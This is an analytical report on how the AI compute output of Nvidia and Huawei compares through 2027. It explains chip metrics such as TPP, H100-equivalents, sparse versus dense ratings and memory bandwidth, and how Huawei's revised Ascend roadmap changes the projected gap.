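# Nvidia and Huawei AI Compute Through 2027: The Projected Gap and How It Is Measured

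## The chips, their makers and the units used to compare them

Nvidia, an American company, is the world's largest designer of AI accelerators, the processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Huawei is China's largest designer of accelerators, which it sells there under the name Ascend. The US government has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese buyers since 2022, so how much computing power Huawei can supply in their place matters to trade policy and to the two countries' competition in AI. Analysts usually estimate this by adding up the performance of all the chips each company makes in a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts Huawei's total for 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

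A figure like that depends on a count of chips and a conversion rate between weaker and stronger ones. The count gets most of the attention and is uncertain, but the conversion rate is a choice that can also change the result a lot. Huawei's best chip of 2026 and its Nvidia counterpart come out anywhere from equal to nearly seven times apart, depending on what one measures.

### Makers and export controls

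Nvidia and Huawei both rely on other companies to manufacture their chips. Nvidia uses TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that runs the world's most advanced chip factories. Huawei also used TSMC until 2020, when the first Trump administration cut off its access. It now relies on SMIC, the leading contract chipmaker in mainland China.

Huawei's break with TSMC was not complete. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of Ascend silicon in 2023 and 2024, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the figure at over two million and say the orders came through shell companies. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, that found logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Ascend volumes up to 2025 are therefore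 a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make on their own. The Ascend 950, new in 2026, probably depends much more heavily on SMIC.

US export controls affect both what China can buy and what Huawei can make. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). McGuire puts the cut-off at the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. The US and allied governments also restrict chipmaking equipment, especially the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Without those machines, SMIC is limited to processes that TSMC has moved past. In December 2024, the US extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had been getting from abroad.

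Policy on finished chips has since loosened. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of its 2022 flagship H100 with faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips in that class.

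### Dies, packages and memory

"Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or a package, which is the finished device. A package contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and usually their memory too. According to Epoch AI, the 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 each. The B300, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip and the usual point of comparison for 2026, also joins two dies, which Nvidia says function as a single accelerator.

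Dies do no computing until they are packaged into finished chips, and there are at least twice as many dies as chips, sometimes far more. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked memory to put beside the dies.

Designers use several dies because large ones are hard to make. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so the share of good dies (the yield) shrinks exponentially with area: yield = e^(−D×A), where D is the density of defects and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that gives a 70% yield for phone dies of 137 square millimetres gives only about 12% for dies of 800 square millimetres. At the same density, the formula gives about 18% for an Ascend die of 665 square millimetres and 35% for one of 400. These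 are not SMIC's actual yields, but they show why Huawei might accept a smaller die in the 950. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, which determines how densely a factory can pack transistors. Names such as "7 nm" no longer measure any part of the transistor, so density is a better way to compare processes. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production reaches about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. The B300 uses an older, 5 nm-class TSMC process.

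High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory dies. The stacks sit beside the logic dies on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring. Thousands of short connections carry data between them, far faster than ordinary memory on a circuit board can deliver it. Nvidia's B300 has eight stacks, which hold 288 GB in total and provide 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth. Huawei's 950DT has four, with 144 or 96 GB and 4 TB/s.

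### Number formats, prefill and decode

AI models are mostly large tables of numbers, called weights, and a chip can work on them at different precisions. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but each number takes less memory and each operation needs less silicon. Halving the bits therefore typically doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. It has no FP4 mode, which Nvidia added with Blackwell. Huawei's first chips with FP8 and FP4 are the 950 series.

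A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, the hardware processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes about the same arithmetic in either stage, roughly two operations per weight, but decode needs far more memory traffic per token. During prefill, the chip fetches a weight once and applies it to every token of the prompt, perhaps thousands of them. During decode, it reads the weights again for each new token, along with the KV cache, a growing record of the conversation so far. Prefill speed therefore depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic, while decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

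Huawei has built its 2026 range around this difference. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the keynote in which Eric Xu (2025) set out the company's plans, describes the 950PR as the chip for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT as the one for decode and training. Both use the same logic die, but the PR has cheaper memory that moves only 1.6 TB/s. Xu calls this memory a low-cost HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops, and that Huawei chose it because China could make it in quantity. Any estimate of Huawei's production based on HBM supply depends on which description is used.

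### The sum behind every comparison

Every projection of compute output, the computing power that a company's chips add up to in a year, uses the same sum over chip types:

output = (units of type 1 × performance of type 1) + (units of type 2 × performance of type 2) + …

In Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026, Huawei makes 1.5 million chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or 0.59 of an H100 each. Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 3.9 each. Nvidia therefore makes about 3.9 times as many chips, and they are on average 6.6 times as powerful, so their total computing power is about 26 times that of Huawei's chips. Errors multiply too. If an analyst overestimates both Huawei's chip count and its performance per chip by 20%, the total is 44% too high.

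Output is what a company or country produces in a year, while installed stock is everything it has in use at a given date. This year's stock equals last year's plus the year's output and imports, minus exports and whatever has broken down or been retired. Imports add a lot to China's stock. According to estimates collected by Blablová and Rahman, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while roughly a million Nvidia chips legally reached Chinese customers. Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's therefore doesn't measure China's computing power as a percentage of America's, though people often treat the two figures as the same.

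Timing also complicates comparisons slightly, because a chip can be made in one year, sold in the next and switched on later still. For 2025, Epoch AI compares the 800,000 chips Huawei produced with the 4.5 million Nvidia sold. The mismatch between production and sales hardly matters when the gap is this wide, but it could affect a comparison of growth rates.

### Counts, operations per second and TPP

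The simplest unit is the chip count, which companies, officials and reporters all use. It is the right unit for judging factories but not computing power, because a 910B and a B300 each count as one chip.

Vendors advertise a chip's peak FLOP/s, the maximum number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second. This is the number of multiply-accumulate circuits times the clock speed times two, because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The figure is meaningful only when the precision is known, and it should be the dense rate, which counts only operations the chip actually performs. Real workloads achieve only part of the peak, and that share, called utilisation, differs between Nvidia's software and Huawei's.

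US regulators needed one number that would cover every format, and they settled on total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in the technical notes of the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the 2 follows the datasheet convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. In practice, TPP is the TFLOPS on the datasheet multiplied by the number of bits in the format. If formats give different results, the highest counts. Only dense rates qualify, and regulators use the highest figure the manufacturer claims.

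A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, which is equivalent to 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits or 600 at 8 bits. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needs one if its performance density is 5.92 or higher. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. This second test covers small, modern chips that a buyer could use together.

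Multiplying speed by bit length gives a chip the same score in each format as long as halving the bits doubles the speed. For the H100, 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to about 15,800. At its roadmap ratings, the 950DT scores 8,000 in either FP8 or FP4. The B300 scores higher in FP4 because Nvidia gave it extra FP4 capacity, so its TPP depends heavily on the rule that the highest value counts.

TPP started as a threshold for single chips, and officials now add it up across chips. Exporters must total the TPP of every chip in a licence application, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* capped exports under that exception at 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. McGuire also multiplies TPP by chip counts to compare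 Nvidia's and Huawei's yearly production.

### H100-equivalents, bandwidth, power and price

TPP runs to awkwardly large numbers, and most readers have no feel for them. Epoch AI divides by the H100 instead and reports H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = the chip's dense FP8 rate ÷ 1,979 TFLOPS

The 950DT is then worth 0.51 of an H100. The body of Epoch AI's article describes the measure as a ratio of TPP, while a footnote gives the FP8 formula, and the two give different results for the newest Nvidia chips. A B300 is worth 2.3 H100s at FP8 and 3.4 by TPP. Epoch AI says that H100e leaves out memory, the network between chips, the shape of the workload, the speed that each user needs, and software.

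Memory bandwidth, in TB/s, is the rate at which data moves between memory and logic. Epoch AI also converts it to H100-equivalents and publishes a second set of totals on that basis. Regulators' 2023 chip thresholds are based only on arithmetic performance, but their case-by-case review of January 2026 also limits bandwidth. The review is open only to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and the B300 exceeds both limits.

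Data-centre builders plan in megawatts because the power supply often limits how many chips a site can hold. Converting megawatts into computing capacity requires knowing the chips' performance per watt. Nvidia's specification for the eight-chip DGX B300 server lists a power draw of about 14 kW. Huawei gives a maximum of 14.5 kW for its Atlas 650E server, which holds eight 950DTs. A megawatt would therefore run about 70 of either server. The Nvidia servers would supply roughly 7.7 million TFLOPS of dense FP4 and the Huawei servers 0.86 million, a ratio of about nine to one. The ratio is rough because Nvidia's power figure is approximate and Huawei's is a maximum.

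Claims about performance per megawatt depend on what is counted. Nvidia advertises up to 50 times more throughput per megawatt for Blackwell Ultra than for Hopper, the H100's generation. The table in Blablová and Rahman gives the B300 only about 1.5 times the H100's FP16 arithmetic per watt. Both figures can be correct because Nvidia counts tokens in one favourable kind of low-latency service and includes gains from new software and number formats, while the table compares peak operations in a format that both chips share.

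Buyers can compare chips by performance per dollar, but prices for Ascend chips are hard to find. There is some precedent for Huawei doing well on this measure, since the Ascend 910B offered about the same FP16 performance per dollar as the H100. It had a bit over a third of the H100's FP16 performance and cost around $16,000, against the H100's original retail price of $44,000. Blablová and Rahman add that slower memory and links made the 910B less useful for large modern workloads than this comparison suggests.

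### One pair of chips, several gaps

Most of the inputs for comparing the B300 with the 950DT are public. Xu listed the 950 series at 1 PFLOPS (1,000 TFLOPS) in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4, and the 950DT at 4 TB/s of bandwidth. The DGX B300 has 108 PFLOPS of dense FP4 across eight chips, or 13.5 PFLOPS per chip, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

The best figure for the B300's dense FP8 rate is 4.5 PFLOPS per chip in the server version. Nvidia lists 72 PFLOPS for the server, or 9 per chip. DigitalOcean labels that figure as sparse, a rating that assumes the chip can skip half the work, so the dense rate should be half as high. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 GPU* gives 5 dense and 10 sparse for the slightly faster version in Nvidia's rack systems. Nvidia's specification for the rack marks 720 PFLOPS for 72 chips as "without sparsity", which would make the dense rate 10 per chip. That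 label is probably a mistake, because the chip's FP16 rate is about 2.5 PFLOPS and the FP8 rate is usually double that.

| Measure | H100 | Ascend 950DT | B300 | B300 ÷ 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16, PFLOPS | 0.989 | not in the roadmap | about 2.5 | – |
| Dense FP8, PFLOPS | 1.979 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Dense FP4, PFLOPS | no FP4 mode | 2 | 13.5 | 6.75 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 8,000 | 54,000 | 6.75 |
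| H100e (at FP8) | 1 | 0.51 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Price assumed by Epoch AI | – | $20,000 | $40,000 | 2 |
| Dense FP4, TFLOPS per dollar | – | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| Dense FP8, TFLOPS per dollar | – | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.25 |
| Bandwidth, GB/s per dollar | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Some of these ratios deserve more trust than others, but no single one is correct. The 6.75 at FP4 comes straight from the makers' ratings and can be roughly split into two factors. The B300 has around 2.1 times the logic area of the 950, because Blackwell's dies are about as large as lithography allows, at some 850 square millimetres each. The remaining factor of 3.2 comes from doing more arithmetic per square millimetre, through denser transistors, a higher power budget and circuits that Nvidia designed for FP4.

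The price rows are much less certain. Epoch AI says that no authoritative price exists for the 950DT and uses $20,000 as a reasonable assumption. The tie on bandwidth per dollar depends on that assumption. At $15,000 the Huawei chip would lead by a third, and at $25,000 Nvidia's would lead by a quarter. The FP4 result is less sensitive to the assumed price, since Huawei would have to sell the 950DT for about $5,900 to match the B300 at $40,000. Rankings by performance per dollar and by total output can differ without either being wrong, because a good price is of little use to a customer who cannot get the chip.

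Huawei lists its Atlas 650E server at 12.48 PFLOPS of FP4 and 6.43 PFLOPS of FP8 across eight 950DT chips. That is 1.56 and 0.80 PFLOPS per chip, about a fifth below the roadmap. At these ratings, the B300 is 8.7 times as fast at FP4 and 5.6 times as fast at FP8, and the 950DT equals 0.41 of an H100 instead of 0.51. The server uses the 96 GB version of the chip, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. If most of those chips have the lower ratings, a forecast based on the roadmap will overstate Huawei's computing power.

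### Where ratings mislead

Sparse ratings are the most common source of error. Nvidia's chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros in a model follow a set pattern. The sparse rating applies only to models that meet this condition, and most language models do not. The headline FP4 figure on the DGX B300 page is the sparse rating of 144 PFLOPS, or 18 per chip. Comparing that with the 950DT's 2 PFLOPS gives a gap of 9 times, instead of 6.75 times with the dense rating.

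Halving a sparse figure gives the correct dense rate for FP8 but not for FP4 on the B300, where the dense rate is three-quarters of the sparse one. Published comparisons can also mix the two kinds of figure. The table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists FP8 rates of 4.5 PFLOPS for the B200 and 10 for its successor, the B300. The first figure is apparently dense and the second sparse, so the B300 looks about twice as fast even though the FP8 rate barely changed. Nvidia's labels can obscure the difference too. For Rubin, it lists 50 PFLOPS for "inference", which is sparse, and 35 for "training", which is dense.

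Chips are harder to compare when one lacks a number format. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the 910C as supporting FP16 and an 8-bit integer format, but not FP8 or FP4. A strict FP8 comparison would score it at zero, even though it can run FP8 models at 16 bits. Epoch AI instead compares the chips at FP16, dividing the 910C's 752 TFLOPS by the H100's 989 to get 0.76 H100e. That is fair for 16-bit work. For an FP8 model, however, the H100 can use its 1,979 FP8 TFLOPS while the 910C is still limited to 752, so the 910C is worth only 0.38 H100e.

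This choice also affects whether Huawei's newest chip, the 950, counts as an advance. Its TPP is about 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C, which McGuire takes as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling. But if the 910C has to run FP8 and FP4 models in 16-bit formats, the 950 is a third faster on FP8 models and 2.7 times as fast on FP4 models. Whether the 950 is slower for customers therefore depends on which formats they use.

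Comparisons also depend on how a unit counts 4-bit arithmetic (FP4). Finished models often run well in FP4, but training in it is harder, and much training still uses 16 or 8 bits. A unit that rates each chip at its best format counts Nvidia's FP4 speed in full, whether or not the customer uses it. One B300 equals 6.8 H100s in raw operations per second with each chip at its best format, 3.4 by TPP, and 2.3 with both at FP8.

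Published estimates of the gap vary with the measure used. Blablová and Rahman put the best Nvidia chip of mid-2025 at 3 times the 910C at FP16. A few months later, McGuire put the ratio at about 5, measured by TPP. The B300 had come out in between, but it raises the 16-bit ratio only to 3.3. McGuire's figure matches the FP4 TPP of the B300's rack version, 60,000, divided by the 910C's 12,000. McGuire writes that TPP understates the American lead because it leaves out the benefits of 8-bit and 4-bit formats. That is right for the H100, but the B300's TPP, as legally defined, already includes much of the benefit.

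### Which unit suits which job

For training, the best single figure is dense FLOP/s at the precision of the training run, usually FP16 or FP8. H100e at FP8 works well enough for totals, and by that measure the B300 is 4.5 times the 950DT. McGuire adds that training needs high memory bandwidth and that the links between chips are very important, because very large numbers of chips have to work on one model at the same time. Units that add up single chips don't measure those links.

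A rough calculation shows when memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, limits a chip during the two stages of inference. If a model's weights are stored in FP8, at one byte each, and *n* tokens share each fetch of a weight, the chip does 2*n* operations for every byte it reads. The 950DT can do 1,000 trillion operations and read 4 trillion bytes a second, or 250 operations per byte, so bandwidth limits it until about 125 tokens share each fetch. The threshold is about 280 tokens for the B300 and about 310 for the 950PR.

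A prompt of several thousand tokens exceeds all of these thresholds, so arithmetic speed limits prefill. The right unit is dense FLOP/s at FP8, or at FP4 if the operator serves the model in that format. The 950PR's slow memory matters little here, and the B300 leads it by a factor of 4.5 at FP8 or 6.75 at FP4.

Decode for a single user has *n* = 1, far below every threshold, so almost all of either chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Memory bandwidth is therefore the unit to use, and by that measure the B300's lead shrinks to a factor of 2. Operators raise *n* by serving many users together, but the chip must read a separate KV cache for each user, so long conversations keep the memory busy even in a large batch.

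The gap in total output also depends on the unit. When Epoch AI counts only the chips that Huawei could build with Chinese-made HBM in 2026, Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times larger measured by arithmetic and 71 times larger measured by memory bandwidth.

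## What the companies' published roadmaps show

Nvidia and Huawei announce chips a year or more before they sell them. Anyone projecting compute output to 2027 has to take each chip's performance from those announcements, so a revised roadmap changes the projection even if the number of chips produced stays the same. Huawei revised its roadmap on 17 September 2026, and the best-known estimates of the per-chip gap use the older version.

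### Huawei's roadmap and its revision

Xu presented the first version of Huawei's roadmap in September 2025 and promised a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, presented the second version a year later. He split the 960 into a DT chip and a PR chip, as Huawei had done with the 950. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third for the 960PR. Xu had promised the 960 for the fourth quarter, so the 960DT is now due nine months earlier than first planned and the 960PR three months earlier.

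The specifications in the lower half of this table come from *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), in which the Russian trade site ServerNews summarizes reporting by The Register.

| Roadmap | Chip | Due | FP8, PFLOPS | FP4, PFLOPS | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
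| 2025 | 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 2025 | 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 | 8 | not settled | at least 14.4 |
| 2026 | 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 2026 | 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| 2026 | 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| 2026 | 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |

The 960DT is the chip Xu described, now scheduled earlier. The 960PR is new, and its FP4 rating matters most for comparisons with Nvidia. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that this rating was double what people had expected. They had expected 4 PFLOPS, so the new figure is 8, which ServerNews also lists. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, gives a similar figure of 120 EFLOPS (120,000 PFLOPS) for a cluster of 15,488 chips, or about 7.7 PFLOPS each. Xu had promised 60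 EFLOPS of FP4 from the same number of 960s. Both totals are about 3% less than the chip ratings would give, probably because Huawei rounded them down.

The improvement is confined to FP4. At FP8, the 960PR is no faster than the 960DT. The 960PR is four times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, rather than twice as fast, so Huawei has presumably added circuits that only FP4 work can use, as Nvidia did with the B300. Huawei's targets for the 970 changed in a similar way, rising from 8 to 14 PFLOPS at FP4 but slipping from 4 to 3.6 at FP8. The 970 is now 75% better than Huawei promised in 2025 when measured by TPP, which counts a chip's best format, but 10% worse when measured in H100-equivalents at FP8.

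### Nvidia's roadmap and its delays

In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, set out the company's plans through 2028. Rubin was to follow the B300, then Rubin Ultra, then a generation called Feynman. Epoch AI lists the 72-chip Rubin rack for the second half of 2026 and models Nvidia's output for that year as mainly B300s and Rubins. Rubin's dense FP4 rating is 35 PFLOPS, 2.6 times the B300's, and its memory bandwidth is 22 TB/s, compared with 8 TB/s for the B300.

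Rubin Ultra's release date and memory capacity have become much less certain. In September 2025, Xu described Nvidia's large Rubin Ultra system, the NVL576, as a 2027 product, but Epoch AI cites more recent reports that the denser Rubin Ultra racks have slipped to 2028. The chip was initially reported to have 1 TB of memory, but Nvidia is now reportedly considering versions with as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce and expensive.

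Epoch AI's median guess for the 2028 version of Rubin Ultra is 38 PFLOPS of FP4, 256 GB of memory and 31 TB/s of bandwidth. The FP4 figure assumes that Rubin Ultra has the same amount of logic as Rubin and a slightly higher clock speed. Epoch AI's FP4 range is 35 to 70 PFLOPS, from no improvement on Rubin to double, which is very wide for a chip that Nvidia announced in 2025. Some Rubin Ultras could still ship in 2027 in smaller systems despite the late racks, but Rubin is the safer choice for a 2027 comparison.

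Nvidia also switched from counting dies to counting packages, so it renamed the Rubin rack from NVL144 to NVL72. In his keynote, Xu used the older name and said Huawei's largest 950 system had 56.8 times as many processors. That ratio compares Huawei's packages with Nvidia's dies. Counting packages for both companies gives a ratio of about 114.

### Two estimates of about 17

In December 2025, McGuire expected the gap in TPP between the two companies' best chips to widen from about five times to 17 times by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects a gap of roughly 17.5 times in 2027, measured at FP4. Both figures come from dividing Nvidia's announced ratings by Huawei's, probably for the same two chips, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

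Epoch AI's figure is what you get from dividing Rubin's 35 PFLOPS by the 950's 2. McGuire's takes more working out. Seventeen times the 950's TPP of 8,000 is 136,000, and Nvidia's 2025 plans for Rubin come close to that. Xu claimed that the largest 950 system, at 8 EFLOPS of FP8, would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144. If so, the Nvidia rack was rated at about 1.19 EFLOPS, and each of its 72 chips at 16.6 PFLOPS. That is a TPP of about 133,000, or 16.6 times the 950's. (If Xu was comparing FP4 rates instead, the TPP comes out the same.)

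McGuire's factor of 17 seems to compare Rubin's dense rating with the 950. Rubin's sparse rating and the older 910C would give almost the same ratio. The 910C has the highest TPP of Huawei's chips before the 960, at 12,000, and Rubin's sparse rating of 50 PFLOPS would give it a TPP of 200,000, which is 16.7 times as much. But McGuire's production estimates make that pair unlikely. In the high scenario for 2026, Huawei makes a million 910Cs and a million 950s, with a combined TPP of 20 billion, which McGuire puts at about 4% of Nvidia's total. Nvidia's 6.75 million chips must then average about 74,000. If four-fifths of them are B300s at 60,000 each, the rest, presumably Rubins, average around 130,000, well below the 200,000 that the sparse rating would give.

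The estimates may instead compare Rubin Ultra with Huawei's 960. Both companies originally planned to double their chips' performance in late 2027, so the ratio would also be 17.5, using the most optimistic figure of 70 PFLOPS for Rubin Ultra and 4 PFLOPS for the 960. When the estimates were published, it made no difference which pair they used. It matters now because Huawei has moved the 960 earlier and Nvidia has delayed Rubin Ultra.

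### The gap with the revised chips

| Pair | FP4 ratio | Bandwidth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| B300 ÷ 950DT | 6.75 | 2 |
| Rubin ÷ 950DT | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Rubin ÷ 960DT | 8.75 | 2.3 |
| Rubin ÷ 960PR | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| Rubin Ultra (Epoch AI's median) ÷ 960DT | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Rubin Ultra (Epoch AI's median) ÷ 960PR | 4.75 | 12.9 |

If Huawei keeps to its new dates, the 17.5-fold gap at FP4 will last a fairly short time, from Rubin's arrival until the 960DT's in early 2027. The gap then halves to 8.75, and halves again to 4.4 with the 960PR. The 4.4 figure is the most favorable to Huawei, but it applies only to prefill and similar work in FP4. For decode, where bandwidth matters most, the 960PR is further behind Rubin than the 950DT is. If Xu's comparison with the NVL144 was in FP8, Rubin's performance in that format is a little over eight times that of either version of the 960.

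The 960DT should do best on bandwidth. Its 9.6 TB/s would exceed the 8 TB/s of Nvidia's B300, about a year and a half after the B300 came out, but would still be less than half of Rubin's bandwidth.

Analysts often express the gap in years instead. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's work published a week after the revision, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei about four years behind and expect it to stay there until 2030. The four-year estimate is right for FP8, where the 960's 2 PFLOPS only match the H100, which began shipping in 2022. For FP4 the lag may be shorter. When Huawei's target for the 970 was 8 PFLOPS, Epoch AI expected that chip to be the first Ascend close to the B200, an Nvidia chip from late 2024. The 960PR is also rated at 8 PFLOPS and is due in the third quarter of 2027, less than three years after the B200.

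McGuire's forecast that Huawei would have nothing better than the H200 until the end of 2027 also needs updating by nine months. Even then, the 960DT's arithmetic rating is only slightly higher, with a TPP of 16,000 compared with about 15,800 for both the H200 and the H100.

### What Huawei has to work with

Huawei's manufacturing process will hardly improve over this period. According to Epoch AI, SMIC will make both the 950 and the 960 on its N+3 process, which fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Rubin. The 970 will probably move to N+4, which is only about 20% denser. TSMC plans to make chips on a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density advantage to stay at about two to one through 2030.

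Nvidia can therefore fit roughly twice as many transistors into the same area, before any differences in design. Huawei can respond by putting larger dies, or more of them, in each package. The 950 has about 800 square millimetres of logic. If Huawei doubled its performance purely by adding area, the 960 would need about 1,600, nearly as much as Nvidia's Blackwell. Tom's Hardware doesn't think the 960 is simply two 950s, because the 960 supports a new 4-bit format and its links to other chips are barely faster. Some of the gain may come from design or clock speed, but doubling speed in every format on an unchanged process almost certainly requires a good deal more silicon.

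Large dies and packages are expensive to make on an immature process. Large dies have lower yields, and packages with more dies and memory stacks have more connections that can fail, with each failure wasting more good parts. Epoch AI therefore calls Huawei's near-term roadmap largely a packaging roadmap. Nvidia is also making its packages bigger. TSMC plans packages 5.5 times the size of the largest printable die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

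Low-precision formats are the cheaper way to a higher rating. Somala and Bye describe a sevenfold improvement over two generations, which is the 950's 2 PFLOPS of FP4 against the 970's 14. At FP8 the improvement is only 3.6 times. The sevenfold gain can be split roughly into three factors:

7 ≈ 1.2 (denser transistors) × 3 (more silicon, better design, faster clocks) × 1.9 (extra speed in FP4 alone)

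This split is rough, since 20% more transistors don't necessarily make a chip 20% faster. Still, a customer who trains in FP8 would lose nearly half of the sevenfold rating, while an AI company that serves its finished models in FP4 would get all of it.

Huawei's longer-term answer to the density problem is to stack circuits vertically. Its method, LogicFolding, splits the circuits between two or more bonded layers of silicon, so that more transistors fit over the same area of the package. Signals also travel less far, because a short vertical connection can replace a long wire across the die. Huawei is trying this first in its Kirin phone chips and reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre for the 2026 model. The first Ascend chip to use it, the 990, is planned for 2030.

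Stacking is much easier to start with phone chips, because they are small and run cool. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone dies work, so about half of two-layer stacks would work, since both layers have to be good. With 800-square-millimetre dies and the same defect density, only about 1% of stacks would work, even before any bonding failures. Nvidia is also expected to stack logic earlier, with Feynman in 2028, and on much denser silicon. Epoch AI estimates that this would increase Nvidia's advantage in transistors per unit of area from about two times to nearly four.

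### Why the 950 is rated below the 910C

The Ascend 950 has a third less TPP than the older 910C. McGuire suspects the cause is trouble making advanced chips in China, and suggests that TSMC may have made most or all of the 910-series dies. Epoch AI's explanation is that smaller dies have better yields.

The dimensions fit Epoch AI's account. The 910C has about 1,330 square millimetres of logic and the 950 about 800, a drop of 40%, while TPP per square millimetre rose from about 9 to 10. The 950 is therefore weaker because it has less logic area. Huawei also used some of the remaining area for functions that TPP doesn't measure well. Xu said that the 950 would devote more of its resources to vector processing, and the chip has new hardware for running code written in the style of Nvidia's CUDA software.

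A weaker chip can also mean more computing power per wafer if its dies are smaller. Suppose SMIC has the defect density in Epoch AI's phone example, at which 18% of the 910C's dies and 35% of the 950's would be good. More of the smaller 950 dies also fit on each wafer, so Huawei would get about 3.3 times as many good ones. Each has two-thirds of the TPP of a 910C die, so the wafer would provide about 2.2 times as much TPP in total. This advantage shrinks as defect density falls, to only 11% with no defects.

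The two readings are closer than they first look, because choosing small dies for their yield only makes sense if large ones yield poorly, which is more or less what McGuire suspects. The 950DT's design is also evidence against the view that memory is Huawei's only real constraint. If memory were scarce and logic plentiful, it would make sense to put as much computing power as possible beside each memory stack, and Huawei did the opposite. It most likely expected to run short of logic as well, once it had used up the dies from TSMC.

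The evidence doesn't settle McGuire's stronger suggestion, that few or none of the older chips came from SMIC. The teardown that found TSMC logic in the 910C is consistent with that suggestion but can't show where all the other chips came from.

### What Huawei has delivered so far

Huawei released the 950PR, the first test of its 2025 roadmap, on schedule. The chip was due in the first quarter of 2026 and appeared on 20 March in an accelerator card called the Atlas 350, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*.

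The card does 1.56 PFLOPS of FP4, 22% less than the 2 PFLOPS Xu announced, and Tom's Hardware lists up to 112 GB of memory, compared with 128 GB in the roadmap. The lower rating isn't limited to this card, since Huawei's published specification for its Atlas 650E server also works out at 1.56 PFLOPS for each 950DT. One possible explanation is binning, a common practice in which chipmakers switch off faulty parts of a die and sell it at a lower rating. That would make sense for a factory with poor yields. Huawei may also have lowered clock speeds to save power. Xu's total for the 8,192-chip version works out at 1.95 PFLOPS per chip, so Huawei may be keeping its best dies for its largest systems.

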